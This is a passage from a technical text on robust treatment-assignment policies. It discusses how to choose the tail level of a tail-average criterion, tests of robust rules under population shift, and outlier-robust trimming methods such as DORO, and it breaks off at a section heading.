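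### Starting from a group or a known difference

Sometimes the office knows which group it has to protect. If a law requires it to look after applicants with disabilities, who make up 12% of the study population, their average is at least the tail average for any $\alpha$ up to 0.12. As in the example of the men and women, this guarantee may be far below their real average. The sample also limits how small $\alpha$ can sensibly be, since a study of 1,000 people has an effective sample size of 120 at $\alpha = 0.12$.

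The office can also choose $\alpha$ by considering where the policy might be adopted. In the employment figures that Hotz and colleagues give, 70% of women in Baltimore and 84% in Arkansas are without work. If a policy is tested in Baltimore and adopted in Arkansas, the density ratio for women without work is 1.2, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.83. If it is tested in Arkansas and adopted in Baltimore, the share with a job rises from 16% to 30%, a ratio of about 1.9, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.53.

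Those figures assume that women with the same work history do equally well in both places. If the office also thinks that bad outcomes among women without work could be 1.5 times as common in Arkansas, the ratios multiply to 1.8 and the limit on $\alpha$ drops to about 0.56. The office has to guess the 1.5 and can rarely check it. With many covariates, rare combinations can also produce very large ratios, and a single one would then determine $\alpha$ for everyone. It is better to leave out combinations that hardly anyone has, or that occur only among people above the cutoff, where excess weight does not weaken the guarantee.

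### A small sample from the target population

A small sample from the target population can replace much of this guesswork. Mo and colleagues suggest learning one rule from the study data for each size of the uncertainty set, then using the target sample only to choose among them.

Their example has two covariates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which follow independent standard normal distributions in the study population. The effect of treatment on a person is

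$$C(x_1,x_2)=x_2-(x_1^3-2x_1),$$

and the office may use only straight-line rules. In the target population the averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ move from 0 to 1.47 and 1.96. Treatment does serious harm to people with a large $x_1$, because of the cube, and such people are rare in the study population but common in the target population. The average effect of treating someone there is about $-2.7$.

The rule with the best mean in the study population nevertheless treats more than four-fifths of the target population. Mo and colleagues score a rule by its average advantage over the opposite rule:

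| Population | Mean-optimal rule | Robust rule | Best straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.998 | 0.625 | 0.998 |
| Target | 0.293 | 4.823 | 5.310 |

Treating nobody would score about 2.7 in the target population, which is better than the mean-optimal rule. The robust rule gives up more than a third of its advantage in the study population but comes within 10% of the best possible score in the target population.

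This robust rule uses a chi-squared set instead of the density-ratio set behind the tail average. Mo and colleagues cap the square root of the average squared density ratio at $c=20$, which is a chi-squared limit of 199.5. The resulting set contains every population whose density ratios stay below 400, which is the tail average's set at $\alpha=0.0025$, and other populations as well. The chi-squared set is just large enough to include the shifted population in the example.

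With $c$ fixed at 20, the robust rule sometimes does worse than the mean-optimal rule. Mo and colleagues moved the target population's centre to many different places within the set and measured how far each rule fell short of the best linear rule, as a percentage of the best rule's score. The robust rule ranged from 37.4 percentage points worse than the mean-optimal rule to 85.3 points better. It does about as badly as the low end of that range when the population hasn't shifted. They then chose $c$ using 50 people drawn from each target population, with randomly assigned treatments. This reduced the largest loss to 1.7 points and the largest gain only to 82.4 points.

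Fifty people are enough in this example because their data are used to set only one number and the candidate rules differ enormously. They would be far too few to learn a rule from scratch. In a harder simulation, with ten covariates and 1,000 people in the study, calibration lowered the score when the population hadn't changed, from 0.944 for the mean-optimal rule to 0.837.

The office can do the same with the tail average by learning rules for several values of $\alpha$ and comparing their mean outcomes in a target sample. In the job-training experiment, however, it would learn almost nothing from 50 people. The standard error of average earnings is about \$230 with 9,223 people, so it would be about \$3,100 with 50, while the six rules differ by at most \$900 in the study population. The office would need more than 2,000 people from the target population to cut the standard error to half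 that difference. Calibrating with a handful of cases works when the shift makes some rules disastrous, and the office also needs calibration most in that situation.

If the office has only covariates from the target population, it can use the treatment effects estimated from the study to predict how each rule would do there. In the simulation with no shift, this version scored 0.921, much closer to the mean-optimal rule, because it adds no noise from 50 new outcomes. But it assumes the effects are the same in both places, and if they differ, the office will be confident in a wrong choice.

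### A frontier of mean and sensitivity

An office without target data can at least examine what it gains from each value of $\alpha$. Many methods skip this step and set the size of the uncertainty set by a confidence level, so that the set contains the population behind the data with, say, 95% probability. Gotoh and colleagues object that a conventional confidence level has no particular connection to how well the resulting decision performs. Such a set is also poorly suited to a policy that is about to move somewhere new. It guards only against sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows, even though a larger study in Baltimore doesn't make Arkansas more similar to Baltimore.

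Gotoh and colleagues instead plot each decision's mean against its *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which its lowest mean starts to fall as the uncertainty set grows from nothing. For small sets, the lowest mean is approximately the mean minus the sensitivity times a number that depends on the set's size. So as the office enlarges the set, it moves along a curve of decisions on which it can hardly lower the sensitivity further without also lowering the mean. It can stop when lowering the sensitivity further would reduce the mean too much.

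The measure of sensitivity depends on the kind of set. For chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets, it is proportional to the standard deviation of outcomes. For the density-ratio cap, it is the distance from the mean up to the *best* outcome, which is surprising for a criterion meant to protect people at the bottom. Suppose the cap is 1.1 in the example with ten applicants, so that $\alpha\approx0.91$. The adversary raises the weight of the nine lowest earners by 10% and takes that weight from the highest earner. Under policy A, the highest earner gets 20 and the mean is 10, so the lowest mean is $10-0.1\times10=9$. Under policy B, the highest earner gets 11 and the mean is 8.2, so the lowest mean is $8.2-0.1\times2.8=7.92$.

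At levels close to 1, the tail average therefore mostly penalizes policies with very high earners. In a real sample, one applicant who became a surgeon could make a policy look fragile. Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the type of set according to which part of the distribution worries the decision maker. If it is the bottom, they suggest a weighted average of the mean and the tail average at a fixed, low $\alpha$. The sensitivity is then the mean minus the tail average, and the office controls caution through the weight $w$ on the tail average.

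This mixture is also the lowest mean over all populations whose density ratios to the original population lie between $1-w$ and $1-w+w/\alpha$. With $w=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the ratios lie between 0.1 and 3.7, so the better-off keep a tenth of their original share in the worst case.

Among the six rules, with $\alpha=0.25$, the mean-optimal rule has the highest mixture until the weight on the poorest quarter's average reaches about 89%. The rule for $\alpha=0.3$ is best between 89% and 98%, and the rule for $\alpha=0.25$ is best only above 98%. At 89%, a dollar for someone in the poorest quarter counts about 33 times as much as a dollar for anyone else. The office may hold that view, but it would probably hesitate to write it down. The goal "we maximize the average of the poorest quarter" is even more extreme, though it sounds moderate.

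### Certified frontiers

A curve that the office estimates from data has errors. In *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) put an upper bound on every point of such a curve. Their setting is slightly different because their uncertainty sets contain possible outcomes for a single case, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, rather than whole populations. For each set size, they bound the *miscoverage*, which is the chance that the outcome falls outside the set, and the *regret*, which they define as the loss from the robust decision minus the loss from the best decision in hindsight.

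The calculation is short. Take $n$ fresh cases, compute the average loss $\bar\ell$ of the decision on them, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The bound is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell+\frac{B}{n+1}.$$

The second term assigns the next, unseen case the maximum possible regret. With 99 cases, an average regret of \$2,000 and a maximum of \$50,000, the bound is \$2,480. Zhou and Zhu start from a set and report its risk, whereas standard conformal methods start from an acceptable risk and find a set that achieves it. Starting from the set lets the office see the whole trade-off before it commits.

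The guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples of 99 cases. If the office wants to be 95% sure about the sample it has, the bound of Zhou and Zhu requires it to add almost \$7,800 more, and the result is about five times the average regret. If the office picks a point because it looks good on the frontier, it has to check that point again on held-out data. The fresh cases must also be exchangeable with the cases to come, which means that the order of the combined cases carries no information. The fresh cases must therefore come from the target population, and the method does not protect against a shift that nobody has sampled.

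The cost of an electricity schedule is easy to recompute for any level of demand, but a job-training office can't compute regret in hindsight because it never learns what a trained woman would have earned without training. If a lottery assigned the training, the office could use an inverse-propensity-weighted loss, but the weights increase the largest possible loss, which loosens the bound.

### The smallest group that still passes

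Another approach is to fix the acceptable outcome and solve for $\alpha$. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do this for prediction models. They set a pass mark and look for the smallest group size at which the worst group still meets it. For a policy and a pass mark $t$, this is

$$\alpha^*(\pi)=\min\{\alpha:\;W_\alpha(\pi)\ge t\}.$$

The minimum $\alpha^*$ is well defined because the tail average is continuous and nondecreasing in $\alpha$. The policy passes in every population whose density ratios stay below $1/\alpha^*$, so a smaller $\alpha^*$ is better.

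With a pass mark of 5 for the ten applicants, policy B has $\alpha^*=0.3$, because its three lowest earners average exactly 5, and policy A has $\alpha^*=0.475$. B's mean therefore stays at or above 5 under any reweighting that gives no applicant more than 3.3 times their original weight. For A, the limit is 2.1 times.

Li, Namkoong and Xia define groups by attributes that the analyst names, so they use the tail of expected outcomes. In the diploma example, with a pass mark of \$7,000, the tail of expected outcomes gives $\alpha^*\approx0.67$, and the pooled tail gives 0.875. An office that reports $\alpha^*$ should say which attributes it used, since adding attributes can only make the policy look worse.

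This approach lets people debate a pass mark in dollars, which is easier than debating a tail level. In the job-training experiment, suppose the mark is \$1,500 over 30 months, or \$50 a month. Interpolating between the tail levels that Fan and colleagues report gives an $\alpha^*$ of about 0.35 for both the rule aimed at $\alpha=0.3$ and the mean-optimal rule, and 0.38 if nobody gets training. By this measure the two rules hardly differ, and the larger difference is between offering training and not offering it.

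### Good performance and empty guarantees

An office that tunes $\alpha$ for good results may end up with a guarantee that doesn't apply to anything. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) found a case of this in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, where they simulated a buyer who must choose quantities of 50 goods to reach a minimum total weight at the lowest cost when prices are uncertain. They drew 5,000 sets of prices from a normal distribution, used 80% of them to build an ellipsoidal uncertainty set around the average prices, and kept the rest for testing. They then varied the size of the ellipsoid.

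Small sets gave the best combinations of average and worst-case cost. The good results came from sets up to about 12% of the size needed to cover 99% of the training data, and at about 17% both measures were starting to get worse. But the sets that performed well contained none of the training or test prices, so the robust method's guarantee of a maximum cost for any prices inside the set did not apply to any prices in the data.

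The number of goods explains this. In 50 dimensions, almost every draw from a normal distribution is far from the average. The squared distance, in units of the distribution's spread, is typically about 50, and a set that covers 99% of draws extends to about 76. If the limit is 12% of that, or about 9, the chance that a draw falls inside the set is less than one in a billion. The small sets still helped because they pushed the buyer to spread purchases over more goods.

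The test concerns single price lists, so it doesn't carry over directly to the tail average, whose set consists of populations, but the same thing can happen there. In the invented town, an office that must train everyone or no one chooses no training at both $\alpha=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.4$. Because the decision is the same, the two levels would perform equally well in calibration on data from the second town. But the second town lies outside the set at $\alpha=0.4$, so only the guarantee for $\alpha=0.25$ holds there.

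Kurtz and van Parys propose a way to avoid picking one size for the set of distributions. For each size, they compare a decision's worst case with the best worst case that any decision could achieve, and they choose the decision whose largest gap over all sizes is smallest. The gap can be absolute or relative to the best achievable value.

Fan and colleagues scored each of their six rules at all six tail levels, so their estimates allow a rough version of this. In dollars, the mean-optimal rule does best by a wide margin. It is never more than \$78 below the best rule at any level, while the rule for $\alpha=0.25$ is \$900 below at $\alpha=1$. In percentages, the rule for $\alpha=0.3$ does best, with a largest gap of 3.5%, against 5.5% for the rule for 0.25 and 14.6% for the mean-optimal rule. The office must therefore choose between dollars and percentages instead of choosing $\alpha$. That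 may be progress, because a city council could understand the question, but it is still a judgement about how much the poorest people's small incomes should count.

However the office chooses a rule, it can report the guarantee at levels other than the one it used to choose. For example, it can pick the rule for $\alpha=0.3$ and then publish that rule's estimated lowest mean under several caps on how many times any one person can count. The estimate is \$9,451 with a cap of 1.25, \$3,485 with a cap of 2, and \$525 with a cap of 4.

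## Tests under an actual shift

The tail average limits how badly a policy can do in any population in the set. But a tail-optimal policy may not beat the mean-optimal one where the office uses it, because the real target population is rarely the worst one. Learning both policies in one population and scoring them in another tests whether it does.

In most of the tests below, the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know what each person would get under either treatment. Some tests used an uncertainty set other than the density-ratio cap, so their results apply to robust policies in general and only indirectly to the tail average.

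| Test | Outcomes | What changes | Uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line rules | Simulated | Average covariates | Chi-squared |
| Messy training data | Simulated | Covariates or noise | Density ratio |
| Californian counties | Simulated | Effect of education | Density ratio, chi-squared, Kullback–Leibler |
| HIV trial, random splits | Real | Nothing | Density ratio |
| HIV trial, women as target | Real | Mix of patients | Reweighted covariates |

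### A curved effect and straight-line rules

The advantage of robust rules is clearest in the ten-covariate simulation of Mo and colleagues. Each simulated study had 1,000 people, half of them treated at random. The treatment effect was the same curved function, $x_2-(x_1^3-2x_1)$, as in their two-covariate example, and the office could again use only straight-line rules. The researchers shifted the target population's averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and repeated the simulation 500 times.

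The table shows each rule's advantage over its opposite in the target population, as a percentage of the best that any linear rule could achieve there. The regression rule fits a linear model of outcomes and treats everyone the model predicts will gain. The robust rules use a chi-squared set calibrated on 50 people from the target population, either with or without their outcomes.

| Shift in both averages, in standard deviations | Mean-optimal rule | Regression rule | Robust rule, 50 outcomes | Robust rule, 50 covariate records |
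|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.73 | 72% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 1.47 | 45% | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| 1.96 | 17% | 68% | 90% | 91% |

The mean-optimal rule collapsed only when both averages moved. When just one moved by 1.96, the rule still got about 90% of the best score. When only $x_2$ moved, which enters the effect linearly, the robust rules gained essentially nothing. Across all the target populations tested, the mean-optimal rule fell short of the best score by as much as 108%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each patient. The robust rule with 50 outcomes fell short by at most 24%.

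The regression rule has no built-in protection against shifts, yet it beats the mean-optimal rule at every shift in the table and is level with the robust rules at 0.73. Mo and colleagues point out that it minimizes prediction error rather than maximizing the mean outcome in the study population. So part of the robust rules' lead over the mean-optimal rule comes from the mean-optimal rule's own weakness. At the largest shift, though, the robust rules also beat the regression rule by more than 20 points.

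The largest set the researchers allowed, with $c=20$, includes shifts of up to about 2.4 standard deviations. Moving both averages by 1.96 is a shift of about 2.8, so the last row of the table is outside every set they used. The robust rules had no guarantee there but still did very well.

For the tail average, the guarantee would hold only in the first row, because a shifted normal distribution violates every density-ratio cap. A tail-optimal rule might still do well here, as the chi-squared rules did at 1.96, but these results don't show whether it would. They do show that a robust criterion can bring large gains when the policy class leaves out the best rule and the shift moves people to where the class fits badly.

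### Messy training data

The tests that use the tail average itself have neither feature. Qi and colleagues simulated studies of 200 people with 20 covariates, in which the outcome is

$$Y=1+x_1+x_2+A\,(x_1-x_2+x_3)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $A$ is 1 for one treatment and −1 for the other, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The best choice is treatment 1 whenever $x_1-x_2+x_3$ is positive. This rule is linear, so the policy class contains it. Because the treatment only moves the outcome up or down, the same rule is best for the mean and for every tail level, before and after the shift.

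In the first scenario the covariates change. During training each one has a 70% chance of coming from a standard normal distribution and a 30% chance of coming from a lognormal distribution, which produces only positive values, about one in a hundred of them above 100. In the second scenario the covariates stay the same and the training noise has this mixed distribution. Qi and colleagues trained for $\alpha=0.5$ and reported how often each method picked the wrong treatment:

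| Method | Covariates change | Noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression rule | 7% | 41% |
| Residual weighted learning | 14% | 40% |
| Tail average, $\alpha=0.5$ | 8% | 19% |

Residual weighted learning searches directly for the rule with the highest mean outcome. The tail rule halves the error when the noise changes, but when the covariates change it does no better than plain regression, whose linear model is correct in this simulation.

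Halving the error is a real gain, but it comes from more accurate learning, not from protection against a worse population. A perfectly learned mean-optimal rule would also be best in the target population, so the methods in the table differ only in how well they learn that rule from 200 messy records. The extreme values of the noise are all high, and the cutoff formula assigns no shortfall to anyone above the cutoff, so these values hardly affect the tail rule, while they dominate an average.

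Fang and colleagues reran both scenarios, training for three tail levels and testing on clean data, with standard normal covariates in the first scenario and standard normal noise in the second:

| What changes | Trained for | Wrong treatment | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates | $\alpha=0.1$ | 19.8% | 2.092 | −1.695 | −0.656 |
| Covariates | $\alpha=0.25$ | 17.9% | 2.145 | −1.605 | −0.573 |
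| Covariates | $\alpha=0.5$ | 16.2% | 2.174 | −1.547 | −0.528 |
| Noise | $\alpha=0.1$ | 31.4% | 1.430 | −1.349 | −0.594 |
| Noise | $\alpha=0.25$ | 29.8% | 1.463 | −1.300 | −0.550 |
| Noise | $\alpha=0.5$ | 27.7% | 1.504 | −1.250 | −0.497 |

The rule trained for $\alpha=0.5$ has the best average for the worst-off 10%, better than the rule trained for that group. The gap between these two rules is 0.148 when the covariates change and 0.099 when the noise changes. Each average has a standard error of about 0.04 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

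The size of the set doesn't explain the ranking either. When the noise changes, the target population is simply the 70% of the training population with normal noise, so it lies in the tail's set for any $\alpha$ up to 0.7. All three levels cover it. When the covariates change, only three of them affect the outcome, and if the covariates are independent, all three are normal for $0.7^3\approx34\%$ of people. For a rule that uses just those three, the set therefore covers the target at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.25 but not at 0.5, and 0.5 still did best. (Counting all 20 covariates, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0008.)

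Sample size is the better explanation. With 200 people, the effective sample size is 20 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 at $\alpha=0.5$, and only about half of them received the treatment that a given rule assigns. Since the best rule is the same at every level, a smaller $\alpha$ only adds noise. The same ranking appears without a shift. In another simulation by Fang and colleagues, with 1,000 people, 20 covariates and normal noise throughout, the three rules assigned the wrong treatment to 12.0%, 9.6% and 8.3% of patients.

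At $\alpha=0.5$ the rerun has error rates of 16.2% and 27.7%, against 8% and 19% in the original. This gap is larger than any gap between tail levels. The design and sample size look the same, so the difference probably comes from details of the fitting.

Fang and colleagues did better still with a different kind of rule, which used a kernel method to estimate each patient's outcome distribution from similar patients and chose the treatment with the better estimated tail. On the worst-off quarter, this rule scored −0.323 when the covariates changed (best possible −0.142) and −0.114 when the noise changed (best possible −0.016). It closed about half of the remaining gap to the best possible score in the first case and four-fifths in the second. The researchers suggest that estimating the distribution, instead of training for one criterion, may make a rule more stable.

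That may be right, but the kernel rule is not a safe default. In the simulation with 1,000 people and no shift, it scored −0.251 on the worst-off quarter, while the direct method trained for $\alpha=0.5$ scored −0.066. The shifted comparison also leaves out the random forests that Fang and colleagues recommend for general use and the regression rule that narrowly won the 2019 covariate test.

### Counties where the effect reverses

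Mandal built a test around California's welfare-to-work programme, Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN). The original records can't be redistributed, so he generated artificial ones, choosing county averages so that the counties differ much as the real ones do. He trained on 400 people each from Riverside, San Diego and Tulare and tested on 1,500 each from Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The covariates are age, education, earlier earnings, sex and marital status, and the outcome is whether the person has a job.

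He then reversed the role of education. His coefficients imply these effects of training on the chance of having a job, for someone of average age:

| Education, compared with the county average | Riverside (training data) | Alameda (test data) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years less | −12 points | +23 points |
| Average | +10 points | +5 points |
| Two years more | +36 points | −17 points |

His uncertainty sets allow only the mix of covariates to change, so none of them includes this shift. Mo and colleagues allow for changed effects, but that doesn't help here because the effects change sign for a large part of the population.

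Mandal compared the mean-optimal rule with robust rules for a tail set at $\alpha=0.3$ and for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets with a limit of 0.4, all using shallow decision trees. A chart shows the results averaged over 12 simulated datasets. He reports that the tail and Kullback–Leibler rules beat the mean-optimal rule in the training counties, and that the tail rule did significantly better in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. However, the other two sets would need limits of about 1.2 to contain the tail set, so the tail rule could be the most cautious.

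The robust rule's win in the training counties is odd. If the score is the average advantage, a mean-optimal rule computed exactly couldn't lose there in large samples. The best rule in those counties is close to "train people with more than about 11 years of education", which a shallow tree can express. Covariate shift doesn't change the best unrestricted rule, and the class of trees nearly contains it, so the two criteria should select nearly the same tree. The gap must come mostly from the difficulty of learning the tree from 1,200 records.

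One possible explanation is that the adversary in the robust method reweights individual doubly robust scores, each of which includes the chance variation in one person's outcome. When the probabilities of training and of having a job are both near one half, chance moves a score up or down by about 1, while the effects in the table are at most 0.36. The worst 30% of scores therefore come almost entirely from people who happened to do badly under the rule's choice, or well under the opposite one. In theory the adversary changes only the mix of covariates, but in the computation it mostly selects scores that are low by chance. This may well have made the robust trees more cautious about education, though the direction of the effect is hard to say in advance.

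Any such caution would help in the test counties. By Mandal's coefficients, the education rule has an average advantage over its opposite of about 21 points in Riverside, and training everyone has one of 12. In Alameda these advantages are about −12 and 3. A method that learned the pattern in the training counties less closely would therefore look more robust in the test counties, whatever its criterion. If the effect of education had instead been stronger in the test counties, the same caution would have lowered the method's score.

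The result favours the tail set but is only weak evidence for it. It shows that a tail rule can perform better under a shift that nobody planned for. Mandal calls a test on real data from several sites an important next step.

### The HIV trial

AIDS Clinical Trials Group 175 provides real outcomes. The earlier comparison of forests with the direct method used its CD4 data. The trial randomly assigned 2,139 patients to four treatments. The 1,046 patients in the comparison took zidovudine with either didanosine or zalcitabine.

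Qi and colleagues repeatedly trained on four-fifths of these patients and tested on the rest. Their criterion was an equal mix of the mean and the tail average at $\alpha=0.5$, and the outcome was the CD4 count after about 25 weeks. The resulting rule had an average of 401.7 cells, against 401.1 for the regression rule, and it raised the 25% quantile from 286.0 to 287.3 and the 10% quantile from 216.0 to 217.0. The reported standard errors are below 0.1, but they measure only how much the results vary across splits of the same patients. The 25% quantile lies about 115 cells below the mean, a spread wide enough to make an average over a few hundred patients uncertain by several cells, so a gain of one cell is well within the uncertainty.

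The rules that Fang and colleagues tested on the change in CD4 count also differ in the mean and in how many patients get each drug:

| Rule | Share given didanosine | Mean change | Worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression rule | 88.7% | 51.8 | −107.9 |
| Direct method, tail average | 92.1% | 52.9 | −108.0 |
| Forest, mean | 98.3% | 54.0 | −108.8 |
| Forest, tail average | 57.5% | 45.0 | −105.4 |

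The direct tail method behaves almost exactly like the regression rule. The forest rule for the tail moves about four patients in ten to the other drug. Compared with the forest rule for the mean, it gains an average of 3.4 cells per patient in the worst-off quarter and loses an average of about 13 per patient among everyone else, so the others lose a total of nearly 12 cells for each cell gained at the bottom. This rate is better than in the job-training experiment, but it is uncertain because the averages vary so much from split to split.

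Random splits make the test patients resemble the training patients, so neither study involves a shift. Both measure how much tail protection lowers the average gain when the population stays the same. It had no noticeable effect on the average gain for the direct method and lowered it by a sixth for the forest.

Mo and colleagues used the trial to test a real change in the mix of patients, taking the women as the target population. They conclude from their numerical studies as a whole that calibrated robust rules carry over to new populations better than the mean-optimal rule. The women are a group within the trial, so an office using the tail average could set $\alpha$ to their share of the trial's patients before seeing any outcomes. But the method of Mo and colleagues reweights covariates and scores a rule's advantage over its opposite, so even a large gain for the women would not show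 how they would have fared under a rule that maximizes the tail average of outcomes.

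## Outliers, unstable cutoffs and cases where nothing changes

In the simulation by Qi and colleagues, the extreme noise was all on the high side, which gets no weight in the tail average. Mistakes on the low side distort that average much more.

### One wrong record in ten

Under policy A, the ten applicants earn 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 20, in thousands of dollars. Suppose a clerk gets one record wrong, and the office calculates the mean and the tail average at $\alpha=0.25$ from the faulty list:

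| Mistake | Mean | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 entered as 0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 entered as −12 | 7.6 | −4.0 |
| 1 entered as 100 | 19.9 | 4.8 |

Each record has a weight of $1/n=0.1$ in the mean, but a record in the tail has a weight of $1/(\alpha n)=0.4$ in the tail average. Recording a value too low can therefore move the tail average up to four times as far as the mean. Recording a value too high is a problem for the mean instead. However large the number the clerk types, the tail average can't rise above 4.8, because the error only removes one person from the tail.

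A single data-entry error can also reverse the decision. The tail average under policy B is 4.8, so the office prefers B. If the clerk enters one of B's three top earners as −11 instead of 11, B's tail average falls to −1.8 and the office switches to A.

A larger sample doesn't help if the error rate stays the same. If a share $\epsilon$ of all records are wrong and very low, they make up $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the tail. At an error rate of 1%, they are 4% of the worst-off quarter and 20% of the worst-off twentieth. Weighting can magnify this: where the office trained one applicant in five, a wrong record from a trained applicant can have twenty times its ordinary weight at $\alpha=0.25$.

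Earnings can't be negative, so an office can catch a stray minus sign. A false zero is harder to catch because an applicant the office fails to match to the wage records may look exactly like someone without a job.

### Discarding the worst cases first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found the same weakness in prediction models. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records to predict who would reoffend within two years. Training it to minimize the tail loss, which is the average loss on the worst-predicted fraction of cases, gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all cases. The accuracy also fluctuated during tail training, even though the tail loss fell steadily.

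They then removed 1,000 training records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 that an ordinary model predicted worst. On the remaining records, tail training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, tail training deteriorated again, while ordinary training hardly changed.

The flipped labels are better evidence, because the researchers knew those were errors. *Contextures* (2025), which recounts the experiment, acknowledges that the removed records might not have been outliers. They may only have been hard cases. Removing a fifth of the data because an ordinary model fits it badly would probably make any method behave more like ordinary training.

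The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), discards a small share $\epsilon$ of the worst cases and then averages the tail of what is left. For outcomes, the trimmed tail average is

$$W_{\alpha,\epsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\alpha}\int_{\epsilon}^{\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\alpha}q_\pi(t)\,dt .$$

In each training mini-batch, the algorithm sorts the losses, drops the largest, finds the best cutoff for the others and adjusts the model.

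With $\epsilon=0.1$, the office drops one applicant in ten. In B's faulty records it drops the −11, and the tail average of the other nine is 4.67, close to the true 4.8. But if A's records are correct, the office drops someone who really earns 1, and A's score rises from 2.4 to 4.44.

This is a serious drawback for a welfare criterion, because the poorest people now have no weight and those just above them have the most. If the applicant who earns 1 gave everything she had to the applicant who earns 2, A's trimmed score would rise from 4.44 to 4.89. Trimming also brings back the fault of value-at-risk. With $\epsilon=\alpha=0.05$, the trimmed expected shortfall is zero for each of the two $100 bonds that default 4% of the time, but about $63 for the two together.

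### What trimming cannot tell apart

A very low outcome may be a typing error or may belong to someone the criterion is meant to protect, and the value alone doesn't show which. High loss is also a poor guide to disadvantage. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) describes a sentiment classifier for short texts that often misclassified a small group of positive texts containing a particular distracting phrase. Of the 10% of texts with the highest loss, only 9.19% belonged to that group. Most of the others seemed ambiguous.

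The proposed alternative limits the adversary to a weighting function with a fixed number of parameters, rather than letting it choose a weight for every case separately. It can then raise the weight of a recognizable kind of case but not of scattered errors. Of the texts this adversary weighted most heavily, 26% belonged to the group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) similarly found that a restricted adversary picked out minority groups in two image datasets more precisely than unrestricted tail weighting did. A restricted adversary works only if the disadvantaged group is simple to describe. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) tries to infer the groups from the data before protecting them.

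A job-training office, unlike a training algorithm, can check its records. The lowest 1% of 9,223 records is 92 people, and a clerk could look up each of them in another register. The office would then correct the false zeros and keep the true ones.

### Evidence for trimming, and its limits

Zhai and colleagues tested trimming on the reoffending data, photographs of celebrities and online comments. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the demographic or other group that fared worst.

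| Task | Ordinary training | Tail training | Trimmed tail training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Blond hair in photographs | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Toxic comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Trimming helped in all three tasks, though by less than a point on the reoffending data. But the researchers chose the tail level, the share to discard and the stopping point using each group's accuracy on held-out data. They report that choosing a model without group labels was very hard and none of the strategies they tried was satisfactory. On the photographs, the best share to discard was 0.5%, and discarding too much lowered accuracy for the worst group. The best tail level was 25%, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. A tail level equal to the size of the group one wants to protect may therefore be a poor choice for training.

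They also bound the damage when a share $\epsilon$ of the data is faulty. If the average of the $2k$-th power of the loss is at most $\sigma^{2k}$, the model that minimizes the trimmed tail loss on the faulty data has a true tail loss within a constant times $\sigma\,\epsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$ of the best possible, and no method can improve on that rate in general. For chi-squared sets the rate is $\epsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$. With $k=2$ and 1% of the data faulty, the power of $\epsilon$ is about 0.03 for the tail loss and 0.32 for chi-squared sets. Squaring the shortfalls gives the very poorest more weight in the chi-squared criterion, but also makes the criterion more sensitive to false records of extreme poverty.

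Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that these bounds are for the exact minimizer and that nobody has shown that the algorithm finds or approximates it. They also describe tail averaging as the opposite of robust estimation, since it puts all its weight on the cases that a robust statistician would distrust. Their method handles errors in the data and later changes in the population separately. It uses a Wasserstein set for the population changes. For the errors, it replaces ordinary averages with estimates that stay accurate even if an adversary has inspected the data and altered a share $\epsilon$ of the records. An efficient algorithm achieves an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. But the method requires a convex loss that depends on a linear score, so it suits prediction models and not yes-or-no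 treatment thresholds.

To estimate the tail average itself, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, split the sample into blocks, cap extreme values, estimate the cutoff formula in each block and take the median. A few bad records can spoil only a few blocks. If the losses have finite variance, the error due to bad records is again of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. They acknowledge that the method is impractical for policies with many parameters.

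The latest successor to DORO is for survival models, which predict who will die or relapse sooner. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends trimming to losses that depend on several patients at once. Survival losses have this form because a patient's predicted risk matters only relative to the others still alive. For ordinary losses, the method reduces to the trimmed tail average. The paper scores a model by the share of patient pairs it ranks correctly. In a simulation with 90% of the training data from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers, an ordinary model scored about 0.55 on its worse group. Tail weighting without trimming fluctuated widely, while tail weighting with 5% trimmed scored about 0.70.

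Kim and colleagues added errors to real breast cancer data and found that a linear model scored 0.613 on its worst group with trimming, 0.574 with a chi-squared method and 0.501 with ordinary training. On a second dataset the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of almost 0.04 between runs. The researchers chose their settings without group labels, which answers one objection to the earlier tests. But the errors favoured trimming, because they gave the patients at highest predicted risk new survival times that contradicted the predictions, and such records tend to have high losses.

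### A cutoff that jumps

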